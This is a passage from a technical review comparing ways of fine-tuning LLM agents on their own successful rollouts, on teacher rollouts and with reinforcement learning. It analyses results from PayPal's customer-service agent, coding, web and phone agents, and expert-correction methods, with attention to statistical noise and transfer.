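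The title is somewhat stronger than the theorem supports. The two methods solve a problem of the same form but take different training steps, because PPO repeatedly samples from the updated model and also learns from failures. The experiments used models that generate images, page layouts and molecules, not language agents.

The theorem is still useful for agents because it covers filters that make mistakes. A judge that passes 95% of successes and 10% of failures acts like a limited reward that multiplies the odds of success by 9.5. In the two-route task, an agent that perfectly imitated the runs this judge accepted would succeed 86% of the time, and its failures would be the kind the judge misses.

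The two methods share a target but can give different results, because a real model only gets near the target and the methods measure the remaining distance differently. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of successes reduces KL(q‖π), while reinforcement learning reduces KL(π‖q), or an approximation to it. If an agent always succeeds by route A and never uses route B, KL(q‖π) is infinite but KL(π‖q) is only 0.29. If another agent uses A and B in the right proportions but fails 10% of the time, KL(q‖π) is only 0.11 but KL(π‖q) is infinite. An imperfect model fine-tuned on successes will therefore cover every route in the data even if it sometimes fails, while one trained by reinforcement learning will drop routes to avoid failures.

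In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) used this difference to explain why reinforcement learning makes models less varied. They trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof, using a range of measures between the two divergences. Models trained with measures near the imitation end solved the largest share of theorems at least once in 256 attempts, while those trained with measures near the other end solved the largest share in one attempt. An agent that serves customers usually gets only one attempt, so the single-attempt result is probably more relevant to it. Imitation also loses its advantage in variety when the sample is small, because training on ten runs that happen to miss route B makes B less likely.

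### RAFT against GRPO and PPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared these methods directly on mathematics. Their rejection-sampling method, reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), repeats RFT on the model's own rollouts. In each iteration, the model writes four answers to each of 1,024 problems and trains only on the correct ones. RAFT++ adds two corrections from PPO. It weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, and it clips this ratio to limit any single token's influence. The scores are average accuracy on three benchmarks.

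| Method | Trains on failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Training on successes alone gave almost all of the gain. RAFT++ finished 0.2 points behind GRPO on one model and 0.8 points behind on the other, and it beat PPO and REINFORCE on both models.

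The derivation makes the small gap less surprising. Averaged over all of a model's own rollouts, ∇log π is zero, so successes and failures make equal and opposite contributions to the average. Making failures less likely therefore raises p by moving the parameters in the same direction as making successes more likely. With freshly sampled data, including failures changes the noise and the step size but not the average direction.

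The noise can harm training. In this experiment, REINFORCE gave correct answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. When all four answers to a problem were wrong, the update made all of them less likely without indicating what to write instead. Removing such problems brought the largest improvement in REINFORCE's training reward. GRPO drops them automatically because the rewards within the group don't vary, and so does any method that trains only on successes. Dividing by the standard deviation, the part of GRPO that produces the arcsine, added little. This fits Davis and Recht's view that the choice of h is secondary.

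Learning from failures seemed to help later in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. By then its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, had dropped sharply, and Xiong, Yao and colleagues conclude that RAFT++ no longer explored enough different solutions. RAFT++ did better in the later stages when they loosened the clipping, which kept the entropy steadier.

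These results come from many rounds of sampling single answers that a program can check. One round of RFT on an agent's own conversations corresponds to only the start of that process.

### Imitating a teacher's successes

The loss is the same in teacher SFT, but the data follow the teacher's successes instead of q. Let T be any distribution that contains only successes. Karan and colleagues' proof gives

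KL(T‖π₀) = KL(T‖q) + log(1/p)

The agent's own successes have only the second term. A teacher's successes add the first, which measures how differently the teacher succeeds.

Suppose the agent also has a route C, which it takes only once in a thousand runs, and the teacher succeeds by C 80% of the time and by A 20%. Ten of the agent's runs would have only about a 1% chance of including C, so own-rollout RFT would almost never teach it. Training on the teacher's data would teach it immediately, but at the start of training the average loss for the choice of route is 5.8 on the teacher's data, compared with 1.5 on the agent's own. Route B isn't in the teacher's data, so training on that data makes B less likely.

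Incidental details also no longer cancel out. If the teacher ends 90% of its messages with a certain phrase and the agent ends 40% that way, training raises the agent's share whether or not the phrase helps customers. The loss is largest on text to which the agent assigns the lowest probability, so much of the training can go into copying the teacher's style.

PayPal's teacher data brought a much larger gain than the agent's own data, so new behaviour can clearly be worth this drawback. Karan and colleagues measured both effects on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on GPT-5's solutions to chemistry problems raised the model's accuracy in chemistry from 34.3% to 61.8% but lowered its average score on five general tests from 59.7% to 52.0%. On a smaller model, training on the written solutions in a mathematics dataset lowered accuracy on that dataset's harder problems from 31.5% to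 24.3%.

Their remedy is to rewrite the teacher's solutions so that they are closer to what the student would write itself. The student model is given the teacher's solution and writes its own version. The procedure then repeatedly cuts this version at a random point, has the student write a new ending, and tends to keep the new ending if the student would have been more likely to write it without being given the teacher's solution. After many repetitions, the text approaches a sample from q, even for problems the student almost never solves unaided.

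Training on the rewritten solutions gave 66.0% in chemistry and 58.6% on the general tests. In a similar experiment with another model, Olmo, training raised the success rate on some problems from zero to as much as 67%, so the rewriting had not removed what was new in the teacher's data. Qwen did badly when trained on solutions rewritten for Olmo.

This would be more complicated for agents, because every changed tool call needs a new reply from the environment. That would add many simulated calls per rollout.

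### One frozen batch or fresh samples

The result about log p holds exactly only for the first step, because after that the model has changed but the data still come from the original model. PayPal's agent, for example, trained on a single frozen batch.

Yao, Hao and colleagues describe this situation with expectation-maximisation, the algorithm that *Beyond Human Data* also used to interpret self-training. Filtering estimates q, and fine-tuning then raises a lower bound on log p:

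log p(θ) ≥ average over q of log π_θ(y) + a constant

The two sides are equal at the starting weights. If training raises the average log-probability of accepted rollouts by 0.3, log p therefore rises by at least 0.3, and a success rate of 40% becomes at least 54%. So many training steps on the same frozen data can improve the success rate.

This guarantee assumes that the average covers everything in q, but a real batch is a small sample. After a few steps, the model has learned what the sampled rollouts have in common, and further steps increasingly fit their exact wording. Incidental details also stop cancelling out, because they cancel only when the data come from the current model. Sampling again from the updated agent restores the cancelling and shows how the agent now fails, but it also reduces variety. With perfect gradients in the two-route task, the agent would use route A for about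 89% of its successes by the time it reached a 90% success rate, whereas training on a large frozen batch keeps the share at 75%.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The goal was to shorten models' reasoning without losing accuracy. The model wrote new answers after every update, and the filter kept those that were correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, and its accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks went from 59.0% to 59.9%.

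To test how much fresh data matters, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight answers per question for the equivalent of 50 training steps, used the same filter to choose which to keep, and trained the model once through this frozen set. They repeated this seven times. The answers became only a little shorter and accuracy fell substantially, while training on fresh samples made answers much shorter and maintained accuracy.

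That is strong evidence for this task, even though the frozen version got new data seven times and PayPal's agent never did. It may not fully apply to PayPal's agent, because the frozen version was learning to be brief, which changes nearly every sentence, and PayPal's low learning rate probably kept its agent close to the model that generated the data. Zhao, Chen and colleagues call the frozen version "off-policy", but Chuang and colleagues call their own frozen data on-policy because the agent itself produced it.

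Two settings turned out to be critical. The first is the sampling temperature. At 1.0 the model samples from its actual probabilities, and lower values make likely tokens even likelier. Temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6 made the answers far too short and reduced accuracy, and values above 1 made training unstable. If one token decides the route in the earlier example, sampling at 0.5 squares the probabilities, and A makes up 90% of the accepted data instead of 75%. PayPal's team sampled at 1.0, as the derivation requires.

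The other setting is how the loss treats length. When Zhao, Chen and colleagues divided each answer's loss by its own length, short answers got larger updates per token, and after about 250 steps both length and accuracy had collapsed almost to zero. Training stayed stable when they divided by the length of the longest answer in the batch, which gives every token the same weight. Dividing each rollout's loss by its token count stops long rollouts from dominating, but it could cause the same problem for an agent if the team repeats the loop many times. The bias has little chance to build up in a single short run on frozen data.

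Fresh sampling takes much more computation for agents than for mathematics. A RAFT iteration used 4,096 new answers, each checked by a program. That is 2.6 times as many as the rollouts PayPal's agent produced for its whole training set, and every PayPal rollout needs many language-model calls to simulate and judge it. Most teams would have to settle for refreshing the data every few hundred steps or running a few complete rounds.

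## Gains on unseen tasks in the same environment

Chuang and colleagues tested each version of PayPal's agent ten times on the 51 scenarios that had supplied no training data. The tasks were new, but the two services, the "power" customer and the GPT-5 judge were the same as in training.

| Agent | Goals completed | Gain in points | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 65.64% | – | – |
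| Qwen3-30B after own-rollout RFT | 67.11% | +1.47 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-30B after SFT on Qwen3-235B's successes | 70.87% | +5.23 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-30B after SFT on GPT-5's successes | 77.34% | +11.70 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, a teacher | 71.47% | – | – |
| GPT-5, the main teacher | 85.76% | – | – |

### How much of PayPal's gain is noise

Ten runs on 51 scenarios make 510 conversations per agent. If those conversations were independent, a completion rate p would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of

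√(p(1 − p) / 510)

The untrained agent's score has an error of 2.1 points. A gain is the difference between two such scores, so its error is larger, about 3 points.

The gain from own-rollout RFT is half that size. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to +7 points, so the gain is not distinguishable from zero. The result is also consistent with the agent's own data helping as much as Qwen3-235B's. A true gain of 1.47 points would need about 8,000 conversations per agent, or 160 per scenario, to reach two standard errors.

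The real uncertainty may be larger because ten runs of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so 510 conversations carry less information about new scenarios than 510 different tasks would. Comparing two agents on the same scenarios removes some of this uncertainty, but not the part that arises because training helps on some scenarios and hurts on others. Training also adds noise. When Slinko and colleagues retrained a coding agent on the same data with a different random seed, its score changed by 1.1 points on average, which is most of PayPal's RFT gain.

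The gain from GPT-5's data is about four standard errors and almost certainly real. The gain from Qwen3-235B's data is 1.8 standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. After training on Qwen3-235B's data, the 30-billion-parameter student scored about the same as its teacher. The student trained on GPT-5's data closed 11.7 points of the 20.1-point gap with its teacher.

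Chuang and colleagues call the RFT result a "modest improvement" and conclude that both teacher data and the agent's own rollouts help. Their test supports this only for teacher data, though it doesn't show that RFT on the agent's own rollouts fails. An agent's own successes contain little behaviour that is new to it, so one would expect a small gain, and the test was too small to measure it.

### Longer conversations and different judges

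Chuang and colleagues break down the results by number of conversation turns, but only for the untrained agent and the student of GPT-5.

| Turns | Share of conversations | Untrained | After SFT on GPT-5's successes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 40.35% | 74.75% | 82.44% | +7.69 |
| 3–4 | 35.04% | 69.51% | 85.39% | +15.88 |
| 5 or more | 24.61% | 42.75% | 69.44% | +26.69 |

The largest gain, 26.69 points, is in long conversations, where the untrained agent had the most room to improve. These conversations make up a quarter of the total but account for over 40% of the overall gain. With about 125 of them per agent, the error on the 26.69-point gain is around 6 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

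The rows may not be comparable, however, because conversation length depends partly on the agent. If the trained agent asks a clarifying question where the untrained one gives up, the same scenario falls in a different row. This may explain why the trained column, weighted by the listed shares, averages 80.3%, well above the reported 77.34%, while the untrained column averages 65.0%, close to the reported 65.64%. The two trained averages would agree if about 45% of the trained agent's conversations had five or more turns. The mismatch could also arise if the table comes from a separate set of runs. Either way, the total gain is more reliable than the breakdown by conversation length.

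A second check used different models to run the simulation. GPT-5 had been the teacher, the simulated customer, the simulated tools and the judge, and a GPT-5 judge might score an agent higher for writing like GPT-5.

| Customer, tools and state tracker | Judge | Untrained | After SFT on GPT-5's successes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 65.64% | 77.34% | +11.70 |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.75% | 71.89% | +18.14 |
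| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.59% | 79.96% | +15.37 |

The gain was larger under the Gemini judge, whereas favouritism would have made it smaller. In the last row, a different model also simulated the customer and tools, and training still improved the agent's score. In all three set-ups, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the untrained agent, but the trained agent outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1 to 9 points. All three set-ups use the same 51 scenario files, so an error in a file would affect every judge in the same way.

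Neither breakdown includes own-rollout RFT or the student of Qwen3-235B. RFT results on the long conversations would have been useful, because the untrained agent rarely completed those and so had few examples to learn from.

### Coding agents in two harnesses

A little over a year before PayPal's paper, training on a teacher's runs beat training on the model's own runs by a wide margin on coding tasks. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent worked in OpenHands, a general-purpose harness with a command line and a file editor. Its success rate rose from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 3.0% to 15.3% on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. This is a stricter test than PayPal's because the training and test tasks came from different software projects, while PayPal's training and test scenarios use the same services.

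Some of the improvement came from learning basic use of the harness. The 7-billion-parameter version repeated the same action three times in a row on 39.6% of Verified tasks before training and 21.0% after. The 14-billion version left the code unchanged on 44.9% of tasks before training and 14.5% after. The success rate was still rising with more training data when all 491 runs had been used. JetBrains later got the same base model to 30.9% with 5,000 successful teacher runs.

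Pan and colleagues then tried to improve the agent with its own runs. They combined 868 runs in which the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model had passed every test with the 491 teacher runs, and trained the original base model on all 1,359. The resulting model solved 26 tasks (8.7%) on SWE-bench Lite, compared with 46 (15.3%) after training on the teacher runs alone, a drop of about 2.5 standard errors. Adding the model's own successful runs therefore removed more than half of the improvement from the teacher runs.

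Their paper reports that self-improvement "remains ineffective". They suggest that a more advanced algorithm such as PPO, or a stronger base model, might do better, but they did not test either.

Unlike PayPal's set-up, this one restarted training from the base model, using runs from its fine-tuned successor. Pan and colleagues call the 868 runs on-policy, but the model in training was learning from a weak teacher that solved about 15% of Lite tasks. The team also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours the agent's most common habits. One of those habits was repetition, and the fine-tuned agent still got stuck in loops on 18.1% of Lite tasks. If some of the 868 successes also contained loops, training would have reinforced them. That fits what Lauffer and colleagues later found about loops in runs that pass their tests.

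Self-improvement worked a little better in Moatless Tools, a harness with a fixed sequence of stages. Here the models were trained only on their own successful rollouts, with at most two per task.

| Model and round | Tasks solved, SWE-bench Lite | Runs that changed no code |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 7.0% | 56.3% |
| 7B, round 1 | 9.0% | 29.0% |
| 7B, round 2 | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| 32B, untrained | 19.0% | 24.3% |
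| 32B, round 1 | 19.7% | 18.3% |
| 32B, round 2 | 19.7% | 9.7% |

The 19.7% score is the paper's best without a separate model to choose among several attempts, but almost all of it came from the harness. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model already solved 19.0% of the tasks in Moatless, compared with 3.0% in OpenHands. After training, it solved two more of the 300 tasks in Moatless.

The last column, the share of tasks on which the model returned unchanged code, is more informative. For the larger model it fell from 24.3% to 9.7% by the second round, so the model submitted changes on about 44 more tasks, but it solved only two more. Training on its own successes had taught it to submit work in the required form, with little effect on whether that work was correct. The smaller model had failed to produce a change on more than half of the tasks, and learning to submit one raised its score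 by three points. Pan and colleagues attribute the larger model's small gain to the harness's restricted set of actions and to the rejection-sampling method itself.

### A web agent with mostly failed examples

On WebArena, Patel and colleagues tested a weaker form of the method, in which fewer than half of the runs that passed the filter were real successes. Their scores come from the same 812 tasks that supplied the training data, so they don't measure performance on unseen tasks.

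| Agent | Tasks completed | Kinds of task it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "N/A" at once, every time | 4.68% | 0% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, untrained | 7.14% | 15.44% |
| Trained on its own filtered runs | 8.87% | 19.12% |
| Trained on its own runs and on invented examples | 9.36% | 19.12% |
| Trained on invented examples only | 6.16% | 16.91% |
| Second round of training on its own runs | 8.37% | 16.91% |

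The model made up the task, the website, the page it would see there and the correct next action in each invented example. Training on these examples alone made the agent worse. Its runs were about 1.6 times as long as those of the agent trained on real runs, and it took nearly four times as many invalid actions. Mixing the invented examples with the real runs gave the best score, 9.36%, which Patel and colleagues describe as a 31% improvement.

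The trained model completes 76 tasks, compared with 58 before training. The error on the difference is about 1.4 points, so the 2.2-point gain is suggestive but not firm. An agent that gives up immediately (first row) completes 38 tasks, because "N/A" is the right answer to them. The untrained model completes only 20 more.

For the last column, they sorted the tasks into 136 kinds, such as finding a driving time, and counted a kind if the agent completed at least one non-trivial example of it. The net gain over the untrained agent was five kinds for the two agents that scored 19.12% and two kinds for the two that scored 16.91%. Each agent also lost some kinds it could do before training.

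The second round did not improve the score, which was 8.37%, four tasks below the first round's 8.87% and well within the noise. Patel and colleagues found that the second round's data had more examples but a higher proportion of failures, because the slightly better agent had got more runs past the filter and many of those runs were wrong.

### Where own rollouts have helped a lot

In 2026, several teams reported much larger gains than PayPal did, and differences in their pipelines probably explain much of the gap.

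*EvoCUA*, from the Chinese company Meituan, is the cleanest case. To isolate the effect of training on an agent's own successes, the researchers used an early version of their 72-billion-parameter agent and left out the other training stages. Gains are in points on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop-computer tasks, relative to the untrained model.

| Round | Training samples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
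| 1 | 20,000 | +2.61 |
| 2 | 226,000 | +6.79 |
| 3 | 1 million | +8.12 |

The first round used four times as many samples as PayPal's 5,017 pairs and gained about ten tasks, an improvement of the same order as PayPal's. The large gain needed ten times more data and a second round of sampling from the improved model. For the third round, the team trained the original model on all the data collected so far. Quadrupling the data brought only another 1.3 points.

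This scale was possible because another model wrote the tens of thousands of tasks and a program to check the result of each. The team ran each program in a real sandbox to make sure it worked. They removed tasks that resembled OSWorld's, so the gain doesn't come from practicing the test. A judge model then masked redundant steps in the successful runs. Without this masking, the agents began to click the same spot endlessly or give conflicting actions for the same screen, much like the loops in coding agents. For tasks that can't be done, the team kept only the reasoning and the final declaration of failure, whereas Patel and colleagues' filter discarded those examples.

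The Meituan researchers also had to control how many training examples ended in success. With too many, the agent stopped before finishing the job, and with too few, it didn't stop. They say that an agent's own successes are "known knowledge" that adds little information. In the full pipeline, RFT added 3.1 points to the 32-billion-parameter model and 3.7 to the 72-billion-parameter one. Learning from failures with DPO added a similar amount.

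The gains look larger in *UI-Voyager* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that operate a phone. Over three rounds of what the paper calls rejection fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 37% to 73% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks.

Most of that gain came in the first round, which took the model to 64%. The rollouts for that round came from Qwen3-VL models of various sizes, so it was at least partly teacher SFT. After that, the model trained on its own runs, and two more rounds added nine points, still a good deal more than PayPal's 1.47. Each round used new tasks, and a program checked the state of the phone to decide whether a run had succeeded. The new tasks were variations on AndroidWorld's templates, with different dates, quantities and file names, so the test tasks were only partly unseen.

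In the same study, reinforcement learning from the untrained model took about 175 steps to match one round of fine-tuning. From the 73% model, GRPO and PPO both levelled off at about 76%. Lin and colleagues reached 81% with a method that uses an agent's successes to correct its failures. In one task, the agent had to move a marker through a maze. A failed run and a successful run reached the same screen at step 12, where the agent pressed "Right" into a wall in the failed run and "Down" in the successful one. The training example combines the failed run's history with the successful run's response, including its reasoning.

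Ordinary RFT never produces such an example, because all of its histories come from successful runs. The method of Lin and colleagues needs at least one success on the task and a way to recognise that two runs have reached the same state, for which they compare screenshots. In PayPal's simulator, the tracked state could serve the same purpose, though the conversations leading up to it would differ more.

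A third result, from *daVinci-Agency* (2026), uses very little data. The model GLM-4.6 worked through chains of up to five related changes to real software projects, averaging 116 tool calls per run. Fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on 239 of these runs raised its score on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-using tasks, by 47% in relative terms. The runs weren't entirely the model's own work, because a second copy of GLM-4.6 compared each attempt with the human developers' actual change and gave written feedback for up to three rounds of revision. Information about the right answer therefore reached the agent, as it does in Shen and colleagues' repaired travel plans. The gain also reflects how skills carry over to other work, rather than performance on unseen coding tasks.

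PayPal's agent had none of these advantages. It made one pass over 157 scenarios using an LLM judge, without filtering individual steps or getting help from a larger model. The gains also depended on how well the agent performed before training. *T²PO* used a single round of own-rollout RFT mainly to reduce malformed actions, and the small Moatless model improved in much the same way. An agent that already completes 66% of its tasks has fewer such errors to remove.

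### Stronger agents aren't always better teachers

In PayPal's results, the student trained on GPT-5's successful runs beat the one trained on Qwen3-235B's by 6.5 points, which suggests that a better teacher gives better data. But each teacher supplied its own set of runs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the number of runs, the difficulty of the tasks, and the teacher's approach to them.

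Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) separated these in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* They turned Stack Overflow questions into command-line tasks, each with a working environment and tests, and had four teachers attempt them in the same harness. They kept tasks that all four had solved and took about 8,100 successful runs from each teacher. They then trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on each teacher's runs and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate benchmark of command-line work.

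| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Turns per run | Actions after a relevant look | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The untrained students scored 2.5% and 3.4%, so every teacher helped a lot. At both sizes, students improved least when taught by the best agent and most when taught by the worst. But GLM-5 was a better agent than Qwen3.5-Plus and at least as good a teacher, so better agents weren't always worse teachers.

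Yang and colleagues first ruled out two simple explanations for why DeepSeek was the best teacher. One was the greater length of its runs, and the other was that longer runs show how to recover from errors. To test length, they had DeepSeek make five attempts at each of 1,100 hard tasks and trained one model on its longest successful runs and another on its shortest. The model trained on the shortest runs did slightly better (13.9% against 12.7% for the 32-billion-parameter student). To test error recovery, they kept only the 1,700 tasks on which no teacher's run contained an error message. DeepSeek was still the best teacher, at 19.1% against 10.5% for Claude.

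Their explanation is that DeepSeek looks before it acts. It lists a directory before creating a file there, reads a script before running it, and checks the output afterwards. Claude often goes straight to a solution, and a weaker student that copies this will act on guesses. The fourth column of the table measures this habit as the share of actions for which the agent had already inspected the same file or directory. The teachers rank in the same order on this measure as their 32-billion-parameter students do in the results.

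Four teachers are too few to prove this, so the team tested it directly by masking the turns in DeepSeek's runs that contained only inspection commands. The 32-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, but this masking removed 40% of the training turns, so some of the drop may be due to having less data. In a fairer test that masked equal numbers of turns, masking relevant inspections lowered the score more (to 17.2%) than masking irrelevant ones (to 19.7%).

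The most convincing test collected new runs from the same teacher, Claude, on the same tasks, but with instructions to inspect the environment thoroughly before changing anything. The share of actions taken after a relevant look rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the 32-billion-parameter student improved from 15.4% to 19.5%. Claude itself also solved more of the tasks, 95.4% instead of 88.7%.

Each of these comparisons is noisy. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and each student attempted each task three times, so the standard error on the difference between two 32-billion-parameter students is about 3 points. The gap between DeepSeek's student and Claude's is about 1.6 standard errors at that size and 2.1 at the smaller one. The differences are all in the same direction, which makes the pattern more believable than any single result.

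The design also puts strong teachers at a disadvantage. Claude stands out as an agent on the tasks that the others fail, and the experiment excludes those. If each teacher attempted every task, Claude would contribute successes on harder ones, and those might well be more useful than good habits on easy ones. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the study's tasks and their reference solutions, so it may have needed few inspections because the environments looked the way it expected.

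The larger student learned even from failed runs. Trained on 2,500 failed DeepSeek runs, it scored 16.1%, about the same as with 8,100 successful runs from Claude. The 8-billion-parameter student scored only 3.5% after training on the failed runs. The larger student's result agrees with Slinko and colleagues' finding that a student learns much of what a better teacher does whether or not the run succeeds.

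PayPal's data may show a similar effect. GPT-5's accepted rollouts were longer than the agent's own, so the student may have learned from them, in part, to make another service call before answering. Nobody has tested this. A team can't rely on a leaderboard to choose between teachers, but it could train a small student on a sample of each teacher's rollouts as a fairly easy check.

### The student starts and the expert finishes

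Another weakness of a teacher's rollouts is that they become less like the student's own as a task goes on. Lauffer and colleagues measured this by converting the histories of student and expert runs into vectors and comparing them at every turn. The gap was small for the first ten turns, widened sharply until about turn 30 and kept growing afterward, even though the students had already trained on that expert's runs.

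The classic remedy, from a 2011 algorithm called DAgger, is to let the student act, ask an expert what it would have done at each point, and train on the expert's answers. This is awkward for LLM agents because the expert gives only one action at a time and never finishes the task, so there is no result to run tests on. The expert also has to read a new history for every answer.

On-policy expert corrections (OEC) let the expert take over completely:

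1. The student starts the task.
2. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the expert takes over. The harness rewrites the history into the expert's usual format but doesn't tell it that another model wrote the earlier steps.
3. The expert finishes the task, and the run counts only if every test passes.
4. Training uses the expert's steps as targets and masks the student's.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The expert then took over, found the bug, and wrote, tested and submitted a fix. A training set of ordinary expert runs probably wouldn't contain that situation, because the expert wouldn't have spent 29 turns lost. If the student finishes before the expert takes over, the researchers discard the run.

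The 32-billion student was a Qwen2.5-Coder model that had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the expert. The students' success rates on SWE-bench Verified after further training were:

| Further training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
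| Corrections, with the student's steps as targets too | 31.8% |
| Corrections, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

Training on the same number of runs gave a higher success rate when about a third of them were corrections, 40.0% against 36.0%. The difference is 20 tasks out of 500, or about 1.3 standard errors, so the advantage is likely but not certain. A smaller experiment with a 7-billion-parameter student showed a difference in the same direction. Mixing in full expert runs also helped, perhaps because only they show how the expert starts a task.

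The effect of masking is much clearer. Training on the student's steps as well as the expert's wiped out nearly the whole gain. The argument that an agent's own successes point towards a higher success rate doesn't apply here, because it requires the agent to have finished the run itself. The expert finished these runs, some of which would have failed without it. Without masking, the student is also trained to repeat the 29 turns of fruitless searching. For the 7-billion-parameter student, masking made no difference, which Lauffer and colleagues don't explain.

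They also trained students on their own complete successes, with the same tests and the same filter for repetition. The 7-billion-parameter student improved little, if at all, and the 32-billion-parameter student got much worse. This experiment is closer to PayPal's method than the SWE-Gym experiment is, because the data came from the model being trained. In the blog post *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer attributes the damage to bad habits, such as needless file reading, in runs that pass the tests. The filter catches only the crudest of these. The gradient argument covers only the first training step, not a long run on a fixed set of 80-turn conversations.

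Using an expert also raises the number of usable runs. The 32-billion-parameter student passed the tests on 36% of its own attempts at the training tasks, and the rate rose to 62% when the expert took over partway. On a harder set of tasks, the pass rate with the expert's help fell to 12%.

The best time for the expert to take over is unclear. Lauffer and colleagues grouped the corrections by when the expert took over and trained a model on each group. The scores were 31.0% for turns 0–6, 32.4% for turns 7–15 and 32.6% for turns 16–30. They conclude that later switches help more, but the scores differ by at most eight tasks, which is less than the noise.

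Thinking Machines has a related method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the whole run and the expert scores each token by how likely the expert would have been to write it. Most commercial services don't provide these probabilities for text that another model wrote. Corrections need only the expert's output, so a team can use a closed model such as Claude.

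## Transfer to other environments and behaviours

At test time, PayPal's agent received new customer requests but still used the same two services in the same harness. Many fine-tuned agents have to carry their skills further than that, and it helps to separate four distances:

1. New scenarios with the same tools, as in PayPal's held-out set.
2. A new domain with the same kind of tools. An example is a coding agent that trains on some software projects and works on others, as in SWE-Gym.
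3. New tools or a new harness. The job stays the same, but the agent has to call different functions or word its commands differently.
4. A new kind of environment, where the tasks, the tools and the replies all change.

### New rooms, new questions and missing tools

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured how quickly the gains from ordinary SFT on expert runs shrink as conditions move away from those in training. They fine-tuned three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them under familiar and changed conditions. The gains below are in points over the same models before fine-tuning, averaged across the three.

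| Benchmark | What changed | Gain, familiar conditions | Gain, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Unseen rooms | 62.8 | 57.5 |
| SearchQA (questions answered with a search engine) | Different sets of questions | 21.8 | 13.4 |
| BFCLv3 (chains of function calls) | Missing functions or arguments, or a very long context | 15.1 | 1.7 |

The first two rows are at the second distance, and most of the gain remains there. A fridge in a new room still opens with the same command. The third row is close to the third distance, and almost none of the gain remains. If a function is missing, the agent has to notice that it can't carry out the sequence it learned, and successful expert runs probably seldom show an agent doing this.

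Zhang and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance with the agent's own rollouts, without any success filter. At each step of an expert run, the agent tries some alternative actions and the harness records what the environment returns. One version of the method trains the agent to predict those outputs, which a loss mask normally excludes. The other trains it on written reflections that compare the expert's action with the alternatives. Both versions beat SFT in every changed-condition test, by 0.7 to 14.8 points. On the altered BFCLv3 tasks, training on reflections raised the smallest model's score from 5.3% to 13.8%, but the largest model's only from 6.7% to 8.0%.

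### Reworded commands

A much smaller change to the interface can also hurt performance badly. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) took agents trained on ALFWorld and changed only the wording of the available actions. For example, "take {obj} from {recep}" became "from {recep} take {obj}", where {obj} stands for an object and {recep} for a place.

One of these agents was Agent-FLAN, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on an earlier collection of agent runs. It kept writing the old form of the command, received the reply "Nothing happens", and wrote the old form again. Its success rate fell from 67.2% to an average of 30.9% over five rewordings, and to 1.5% on the worst. A second agent, AgentGym, fell from 61.9% to 31.2%. (Fu and colleagues report smaller drops because their averages include the original wording.)

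Llama 3's standard chat version, which had no agent training, scored about 21% on the reworded tasks. The trained agents still scored higher on average, so they had learned something about household tasks, but more than half of their lead depended on the exact wording. PayPal's agent might handle such changes better because it writes its requests to the services in ordinary English, though Chuang and colleagues report no test of this.

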